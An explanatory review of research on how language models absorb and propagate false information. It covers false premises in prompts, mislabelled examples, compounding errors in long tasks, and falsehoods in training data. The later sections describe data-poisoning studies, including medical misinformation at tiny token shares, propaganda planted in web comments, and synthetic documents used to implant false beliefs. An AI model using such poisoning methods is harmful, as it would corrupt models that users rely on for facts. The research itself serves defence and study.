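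The researchers used facts with large gaps to look for the cause in three of the smaller models. Blocking attention from the name to the false statement shifted the models towards the memorised answer. Restoring the MLP outputs at the name to their normal values mostly undid this shift. Attention to the false statement therefore seems to weaken the recall that MLP layers perform at the name.

Blocking attention made little difference with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the models need more layers to identify what a picture shows, so the false statement has its effect too late to prevent recall. To test this, they copied the picture's vectors from later layers into the first layer, so that the models started with the subject already identified. The share of memorised answers fell to nearly the level for names. This fits their explanation, though copying activity between layers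 can give misleading results.

Because the models process pictures more slowly, they are less easily misled by false statements but also harder to correct. Asking them to reason in writing did not reliably close the gap.

### Questions with a false premise

A falsehood can also be hidden in the question, as in "How long has London been the capital of Poland?" In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied such questions with two Llama-2 chat models. One of their examples is why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics. His prize was for 1921.

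The researchers used only facts that a model could state when asked directly, so its accuracy on the direct questions was 100%. When questions about films contained a false premise, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 24.3%. An answer counted as correct if it mentioned the true fact.

To find the heads involved, they used activation patching, copying one head's activity at a time from a run in which a placeholder such as "XX" stood in for the false words. They held the other heads fixed. A few heads had a much larger effect on the true answer than the rest, mostly in the first half of the network. The researchers called them false premise heads and suppressed their output at the false words:

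| Model and questions | Heads suppressed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

Suppressing random heads did not help on the film questions. In the smaller model, suppressing the heads found using prize questions helped about as much on film questions as suppressing those found using film questions. In the larger model, the results depended heavily on which question template the researchers had used to find the heads.

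Yuan and colleagues conclude that these heads concentrate on nearby words and fail to connect the false detail to the subject. The ablations show that the heads matter, but this explanation of their role rests mainly on attention patterns in a few examples. Early heads that attend to nearby tokens may also help combine the tokens of a split word. Suppressing them at the false words could make those words harder for the model to use, so the heads might not be specific to false premises.

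The method also has to be told which words to suppress. Applied to a true detail, it might remove information that the model needs.

### When the prompt is right

A model should copy from the prompt when its memory is out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that Argentina are the football world champions. If the prompt says that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should answer "Spain". A head that suppresses the copying of "London" could also suppress the copying of "Spain".

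Neither always following the prompt nor always following the model's memory is right in every case. Suppose the prompt and the model's memory disagree 100 times, and the prompt is right 60 times and memory 40. A model that always follows the prompt gets 60 right, and one that always follows its memory gets 40. To get more than 60 right, a model has to use other information, such as where the statement came from or whether the fact could have changed.

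Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that in her group's experiments, models were more easily persuaded by false statements about facts that never change, and were less likely to update facts that change regularly. A fact's changeability was a better predictor of whether models accepted the prompt's version than how well known the fact was.

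Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata. But most of that study's questions were about fixed facts, such as a film's director, and frequent edits to an entry don't mean that such a fact has changed.

Results from artificial prompts may also exaggerate the problem. When Augenstein's group tested models on real documents retrieved to check claims, the documents rarely directly contradicted what the models had memorized, and models rejected them less often than artificial tests suggested. The group also compared ways of making models use context better, including changes to the prompt and interventions inside the network, and none was best overall.

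## Do mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes?

Mistakes in the context often lead to more mistakes. A model that reads many wrongly labelled examples starts to give the same wrong labels. A model that answers without first reasoning in writing also makes more mistakes when its earlier answers were wrong. Models trained to reason before they answer do much better, and recover from most errors that researchers plant in their reasoning.

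### Wrong labels in worked examples

Users often give a model worked examples, such as news stories labelled with their topics, before the real question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested what happens when the labels are wrong. They used 14 text-classification datasets, 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, and up to 40 examples per prompt.

The main test shifted the labels consistently. For example, every business story might be labeled "sports" and every sports story "world". If these labels only disrupted the model's answers, it would pick wrong labels at random, but if it copied them, it would pick the shifted label. GPT-J copied them, choosing the shifted label about twice as often after 40 examples as with none on datasets with more than two labels. Its accuracy with 40 examples was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. Random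 labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a mixture of correct and shifted labels lowered it by 12.

The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's prediction at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. After what they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 (of 28) on all but two datasets. The prediction at layer 16 was usually better than the final one, which is why they call the effect "overthinking".

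To find out which components cause the drop, they switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and averaged the accuracy over the datasets:

| Switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLP layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for almost all of the improvement. The results for the other two models in this test are less clear. Switching off the late heads raised accuracy with wrong labels from 42.0% to 46.1% in GPT-2 XL, but lowered it slightly in GPT-NeoX, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

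### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that there are "false induction heads", which match classes instead of tokens. Such a head would find earlier examples of the same class as the current input and promote their wrong labels. In a toy dataset that labels vegetables as "sport", one head at the word "beet" attended to the "sport" labels that followed other vegetables, such as "tomato" and "kale".

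They scored each head by its attention weights:

$$\text{score}(h) = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{n-1}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the total weight on the labels of examples from the same class as the new input, $A_{\text{other}}$ is the total weight on all other labels, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 on the same class and a total of 0.2 on the other two scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on each class scores zero because it doesn't favor any class.

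The researchers used only the toy dataset to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 real datasets, switching these heads off closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, with little loss when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The chosen heads were picked using examples about vegetables and sports but also affected tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, so their function seems fairly general.

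The effect was smaller for less consistent mistakes. When half the labels were correct, removing the five heads closed only 15% of the gap on average, and on a hate-speech dataset the gap grew slightly. Some of the remaining gap may come from heads that the score missed, or from harm done by the ablation itself.

### Learning a wrong rule

Wrong examples can mislead a model even when the wrong answer appears nowhere in the prompt. After "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", many models continue with "7". No attention head can copy the 7, so the model must have picked up the rule "add one to the sum". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All six showed this behaviour, and more examples made it stronger.

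They traced it in Gemma-2 9B using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the connections between components. Their explanation closely resembles the induction circuit:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already prepared the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the unexpected "3", one group of heads attends back to the "=" and registers the difference.
3. At the final "=", a second group attends to the earlier answers and writes the rule "add one" to the residual stream.

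Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads. Each head supplies only part of the rule. For an ordinary answer of $x$, one head promotes $x+1$ and another promotes all digits larger than $x$.

Given 16 examples, Gemma-2 followed the off-by-one rule 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from an ordinary addition prompt made it give the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

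Ye and colleagues warn that removing false induction heads to counter wrong examples could damage useful abilities, because the same six heads also help when the unusual answer is the right one. For example, they help with a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, and with addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50.

Their experiments don't show how large the damage would be. They did not test the GPT-J heads that Halawi and colleagues removed, and Gemma-2 was already poor at base-8 addition, getting only 16% of the answers right when both digits needed adjusting. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the examples are mistakes or a deliberate new rule. A user who relabels categories on purpose wants the model to follow the examples.

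### How errors compound

A model that works through a long task writes its own context. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps without an error is then $p^t$. The number of steps at which this chance falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this is $0.693 / 0.01005 \approx 69$. A model that is 99% accurate per step therefore has only an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 90% accuracy the chance falls below half after 7 steps, and at 99.9% after 693.

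Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that a tiny gain on a short test can mean a large gain on a long task. For example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, mistakes accumulate but do not cause one another, so a step that follows ten wrong answers is as likely to be right as the first step.

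### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needs neither planning nor parametric memory. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and writes only the new total.

The first tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, both from 2025. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run went on.

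The scoring does not count the same mistake twice, so the decline comes from new mistakes. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model wrote 41, and the next word is worth 5, then 46 counts as a correct step.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers grew had to come from the errors.

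Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with no errors in the history, and it dropped further as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

With a correct history, the larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, all from 2024 or 2025, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers suggest that this drop comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples. The most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes, and larger models are better at predicting likely continuations.

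When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the effect disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve tasks rather than to continue text. It may also have helped that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each time. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers, which suggests that they recalculated the total from the list of words.

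Other remedies worked less well:

- Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.
- Asking models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models early on. The checks then filled up the context, and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B considerably. But this also shortens the text, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing errors. It is possible only because each new total depends on nothing but the last total and the current word.

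### One mistake that persists

A model can also carry a single mistake forward without making new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. At each step the model had to number the record, add two integers and recognise records it had already seen. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps.

Serval then changed one number in the model's own history, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true number came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

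Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule would treat a count that stays 10 too high as one mistake, because each step still adds 1 correctly. The experiment shows that the model relies on its previous output, as the task required, but it doesn't show that one mistake makes others more likely.

A single reminder was less reliable than a repeated one. In a harder version, irrelevant text before every message caused the numbering to fail in most runs, and Serval gave one reminder after the first failure. Of the 15 runs that received this reminder, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

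Serval's study also gives weak evidence that errors can increase late in a task without self-conditioning. The model became worse at recognising repeated records after step 200, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. On one machine the rate rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These error counts are small, and the late records were also harder, because some repeated a record from hundreds of steps before.

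### Recovery from planted errors

A model that reasons in writing can correct a mistake before giving its answer. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested when this happens. They took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for school mathematics problems, changed one number partway through each solution, and had the same model continue from there.

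All three models recovered more often when the number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. They also recovered more often when the researchers had replaced ten characters earlier in the reasoning with random ones. This is nearly the reverse of self-conditioning, since damaged text made the final answer more accurate. Yee and colleagues attribute this to visible damage leading the model to expect mistakes. Also, unlike a history of wrong totals, the random characters give the model no wrong answers to copy.

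The position of the error also mattered, although the researchers tested this only in GPT-4. GPT-4 recovered most often when the changed number had already appeared correctly, for example in the question. It recovered less often from a wrong result that appeared for the first time, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. A plausible explanation is that attention can still retrieve the right number from the earlier text in the first case, while in the last case both copies of the result are wrong. The study did not look at attention heads, so it did not test this explanation.

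Newer studies find that mistakes in the context harm larger models less. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted several kinds of error in the reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50% to 60% but did much less harm to large models. Errors in converting units remained a problem at every size.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text into each model's own reasoning and let it continue. Most models recovered almost every time. The two strongest still got more than 99% of the problems right after up to five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own in between. Errors near the beginning did more harm than later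 ones.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after a planted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers reworded the reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%, and the models' accuracy dropped more consistently than it did after planted errors. A confident style may therefore leave a model less able to catch its own mistakes.

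Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the text. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in 97% of cases when it took over the disturbed reasoning of the smallest model, while the smallest model did so in 67% of cases when it took over from QwQ-32B.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that increasing model size doesn't fix self-conditioning, because the tests differ in two ways. Sinha and colleagues filled the history with wrong answers and required an immediate reply, while the later studies inserted one or a few errors and let the model continue reasoning. A larger model can use the reasoning text to check the faulty step. Without that text, it has to produce the next total immediately.

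### Planted errors and natural ones

High recovery rates on planted errors may overstate how well models recover from their natural mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, but a model's natural mistakes are more likely to occur on problems it finds hard.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two kinds of mistake directly. They planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of school mathematics problems. But in 55% to 78% of the problems, the reasoning ended with a wrong result and the final answer was still right. In one case the reasoning ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18.

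Silent recovery also occurred with newly written problems, which suggests that the models were not just remembering answers from training. They were probably not just ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again either, because silent recovery still occurred when the researchers hid the question and left only the damaged reasoning.

Without planted errors, such recoveries almost disappeared, and the model reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all problems. Most problems contained no wrong reasoning to recover from, so a fairer measure is the share of problems with wrong reasoning that still ended in a right answer. By the paper's figures, that share was at most about 11%.

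The reasoning could mislead a reader whether an error is planted or natural. The answer is often better than the text suggests after a planted error, but it is usually as wrong as the text after a natural one.

### Long tasks in practice

In real work, models also use tools, search the web and edit files, and it is harder to tell what caused a failure. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that the agent's own earlier mistakes had misled it in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on an online-shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks in a simulated home. They caution that whether a step is correct is often a matter of opinion in such tasks.

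Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. Their seven types of failure included the accumulation of earlier errors, but as tasks got longer, bad planning and forgotten information became the main types. The types overlap, since an agent that forgets a requirement early may take many wrong steps as a result. Another language model assigned most of the labels, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

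### Is attention responsible?

No published study appears to have traced self-conditioning to particular attention heads. In a pure transformer, earlier answers can influence later ones only through attention, but that doesn't establish which heads are involved or what information they carry.

False induction heads could copy a wrong total or part of one. Function induction heads could pick up a rule such as "the totals are slightly off". Other heads might carry a more general signal that the text contains mistakes. One could test this directly by running a model on a correct history and on one with errors, then copying the outputs of individual heads from the first run into the second. If copying the outputs of a few heads restored accuracy, those heads would be good candidates for the cause.

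Existing work on long tasks does not fully answer this question. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) attributes errors in longer chains of reasoning to competition among attention heads, but it does not study whether earlier errors trigger later ones. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) models how errors spread between positions in the output, using equations from the physics of disordered magnets. Attention's ability to link all positions inspired the model, but the model's links do not represent attention weights. They also run in both directions, whereas a later word in the output can't affect an earlier one.

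The closest head-level evidence concerns outdated information. *When Context Changes* (2026) studies why models sometimes return an old value after the prompt has changed it. In Pythia-160M, removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of these errors in examples not used to choose the heads. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%.

When that model returned the old value, two of its heads attended less to the current one. Their OV circuits would still have promoted the right token, so the fault was in the heads' attention rather than in what they copied. The old value in these prompts was correct when it first appeared, and the model had not written it, so it is unclear whether the same fault explains self-conditioning.

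## How do errors in the training data reach a model's answers?

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, whether or not the text is true, so models learn falsehoods as well as facts. False statements have the most effect when they are frequent and agree with one another. Asking the model directly doesn't always reveal the effect. In recent experiments, some models named a country's capital correctly when asked but still chose wrongly when a choice depended on it.

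### From a false sentence to the weights

During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If it gives the actual next token a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 for $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.01$. The training software then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Berlin". A model that has learned the right capital gives "Berlin" a low probability, so the loss is high and the update to its weights is large. The update changes the MLP layers that add attributes at "France" and the attention heads that bring information to "is", affecting both where those heads read and what they copy. The formula for the update does not depend on whether the sentence is true.

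If $n_T$ texts give the true answer and $n_F$ texts give one false answer, the total loss is

$$L = -n_T \ln p - n_F \ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true answer. The loss is lowest at $p = n_T/(n_T+n_F)$. With 70 true texts and 30 false ones, a model that fits them perfectly gives the true answer a probability of 70%. Software that always picks the likeliest token would then never print the false answer, but with 49 true texts and 51 false ones it would always print it. Real models deviate from this, since other texts about France also affect the prediction.

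### Falsehoods and facts inside the model

If models recall falsehoods by the same three steps as facts, the two should look alike inside the network. Researchers can check this because the residual stream often represents true and false statements differently. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a single plane that separates them across subjects, with "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other.

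Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model internally represents a falsehood it has learned as true or as false. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements then mostly classified the false claims as true and the correct ones as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a different measure of falsity and found that a model trained this way scored no higher on its implanted claim than on true facts it recalled honestly.

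A stricter test did find differences. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, then trained new probes to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, even on topics left out of their training, but missed the most plausible ones, mainly invented recent events. The probes may have detected something other than falsity itself. One of them relied partly on signs of unusual text, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

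To find where in a model a falsehood appears, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as whether the fastest animal is the cheetah or the tiger. When at least half the text was false, the logit lens showed the false answers gaining mainly in layers 25 to 36. Copying the last position's vector from a clean model into the retrained one restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

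Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that false text mainly disrupts the late stages of processing. But attention heads in the upper layers also extract true attributes, so a true answer would appear late as well. The result is compatible with ordinary recall and doesn't suggest that models process falsehoods in different layers from true facts.

### How much false text it takes

Churina and colleagues also varied the share of false text:

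| Share of false text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, at most about 64% |

The paper's abstract suggests that a share of 50% turns more than 55% of answers false, but the detailed results show this only at shares of 90% or more. The formula above predicts a tie at equal shares, so the models' earlier training probably still favoured the truth. The shifts were often sudden, with long stable periods between them.

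*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how the number of false statements in the training data affects a model's answers. Two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on 465 true statements about each country's capital, plus false ones for selected countries. With 500 false statements per selected country, about 52% of the statements about its capital, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, or about 68%, they did so in every case.

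In both studies, false statements made up a large part of the training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a far smaller share in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

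A share this small can still be a lot of text. According to the study's supplement, the larger models, with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% of their training data would be about a million tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The share of false text is therefore a poor measure of the risk. The amount of correct text about the same subject probably matters more, and for an obscure drug there may be very little.

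False text can get into training data without anyone hacking a database. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify public comment sections as one route and present a method for estimating how much of this text survives web crawling and filtering. Developers can't check everything by hand because training sets typically contain trillions of tokens (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Factuality of Large Language Models*).

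### When training texts disagree

Errors do less damage when they differ from one another. Suppose half of all texts give the right answer to a question and the other half give ten different wrong answers equally often. A model that only reproduces these frequencies assigns the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer ranks first simply because it is the most common. If the wrong texts all give the same answer, that answer ties with the right one at 50%.

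In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour the truth beyond this effect. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one from an error generator. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the generator could produce, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would score exactly 50%.

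When the errors in the training data were random, the correct solutions scored 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and close to 50% when the solutions compared were equally long. These models therefore filtered out some random errors but not a consistent falsehood. The exception was a false rule of a different design, against which the correct solutions scored 55.6%. Krestnikov had expected random errors to lose because they are harder to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not.

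Common misconceptions are consistent errors, since many people repeat them in the same form. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test with 817 questions about misconceptions, the language models of the time reproduced falsehoods common among people.

A text's style and spelling can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2-7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version was written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper-style claim the higher probability 63.9% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. With no preference, both figures would be 50%.

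To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed claims to invented newspapers. For some people, additional texts supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's claims even about people without additional texts. It had apparently learned which sources tend to agree with the majority. This helps accuracy if the majority is right, but it could also strengthen a widespread error.

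By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that adding credible people and institutions to their documents, or removing them, made little difference. The results may differ because these documents all supported the same claim, while Li and colleagues presented two versions side by side. Frequency can also outweigh credibility when the sources are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference.

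### From a false fact to a decision

Most of these studies judge a falsehood's effect by asking about the fact itself. Tian and Rizoiu also tested what happens when a decision depends on it. They trained two versions of each of eight models, one with 1,000 added statements of the true capital for each selected country and one with 1,000 statements of a false capital in the same places. They then played a game called Guess the Capital:

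1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model answers seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" It doesn't see the whole board, and its training included no games.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

The rule is fixed, so the choice can change only if the answers change. In the direct test, the researchers checked whether the true or the false capital was more likely to follow phrases like "The capital of France is".

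| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False choices in game, true training | False choices in game, false training | Correct choices in game, true training | Correct choices in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
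| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

After training on false data, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but in the game they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true data.

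The design of the game accounts for part of this gap. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally needs three of those four answers to win. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 42.4% of these answers favoured the false capital. If the answers were independent, and ignoring ties and the other six cities, at least three of four would favour it about 21% of the time, close to the 21.3% in the table. But the rule can't explain why the model favoured the false capital in only 42.4% of these answers when it did so in every direct test. The number of options wasn't the main reason either, since the model still picked the false capital 94.5% of the time when it chose directly among eight cities. The model seems to use the fact differently when it has to check that fact against a group.

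Facts that appear unharmed in the direct test can still produce errors in the games. After training on 500 false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. These apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which Qwen2.5-0.5B switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about 3 games at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. The direct test did not show how narrow the true capital's lead had become. In the smaller model, the true capital was about 100 million times as likely per token as the false one before false training, and about 1.2 times as likely afterward.

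Training on a falsehood also caused errors that seem unrelated to it. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the games fell by 26.4 points, but the share of games in which it chose the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best overall match may be a third city.

Slocum and colleagues found a stronger effect on decisions. Their models used most of the learned falsehoods in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The training texts may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated a short statement in five wordings, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document and found that this variety helped a falsehood spread to related questions.

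A learned falsehood can also spread through the text a model writes. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on false capitals for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the false city's currency or continent for 1 of 231 questions when they only had to give the answer, and for 63 when they had to name the capital first. In the second case, the false capital was already in the text, so attention could draw on it as it can on any of the model's earlier mistakes.

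### Correcting a learned falsehood

Further training on unrelated text does not reliably remove a falsehood. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after such training.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model was first trained on false statements that had completely replaced the true ones. Training on the true statements then restored the direct answers, with the model preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests. However, it got only 10.8% of games right, less than the 12.5% expected from random choice. A model without the false training got 88.4% right after the same training on the true statements.

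Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. Their appendix suggests instead that the correction itself broke the models' ability to play, because the falsely trained models had got 81.1% to 93.5% of games right before it. After the correction, they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. The earlier false training somehow made the models vulnerable, but the falsehood didn't drive their choices.

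The collapse may also be unusual. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. In several other combinations of model and subject, models trained on true statements also lost the ability to play, so those tests can't show what the false training contributed.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

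The researchers trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix.) The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Three runs of each version answered 12 questions about the fires, for 36 answers per version. The claim that police had made arrests for arson appeared in 15 answers after training on the false posts, 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The count for the false posts varied widely across the three runs (5, 2 and 8). Thirteen of the 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson.

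Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would miss more than half of them. To test the effect of the number separately from that of the story, the researchers rewrote the posts in four versions. When the posts mentioned arrests for arson, 7 of 12 answers repeated that claim if the number was 24, and 8 of 12 did if it was 183. When the posts described the charges correctly, none of the answers included the claim, even if the number was wrong.

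During training, the models repeated the false number less often, but its effect on decisions did not fade. When asked how many people police had charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early stage and in 3 of 48 at the end, but they increasingly gave other numbers that were far too high. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24, and the share of wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. After neutral text, 68 of 96 results were also wrong, so the posts can't have caused all of these errors.

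Correct information in the prompt reduced errors. When the question included an explanation of the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false information contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson, although three still contained a wrong number of charges.

### Wrong answers from correct text

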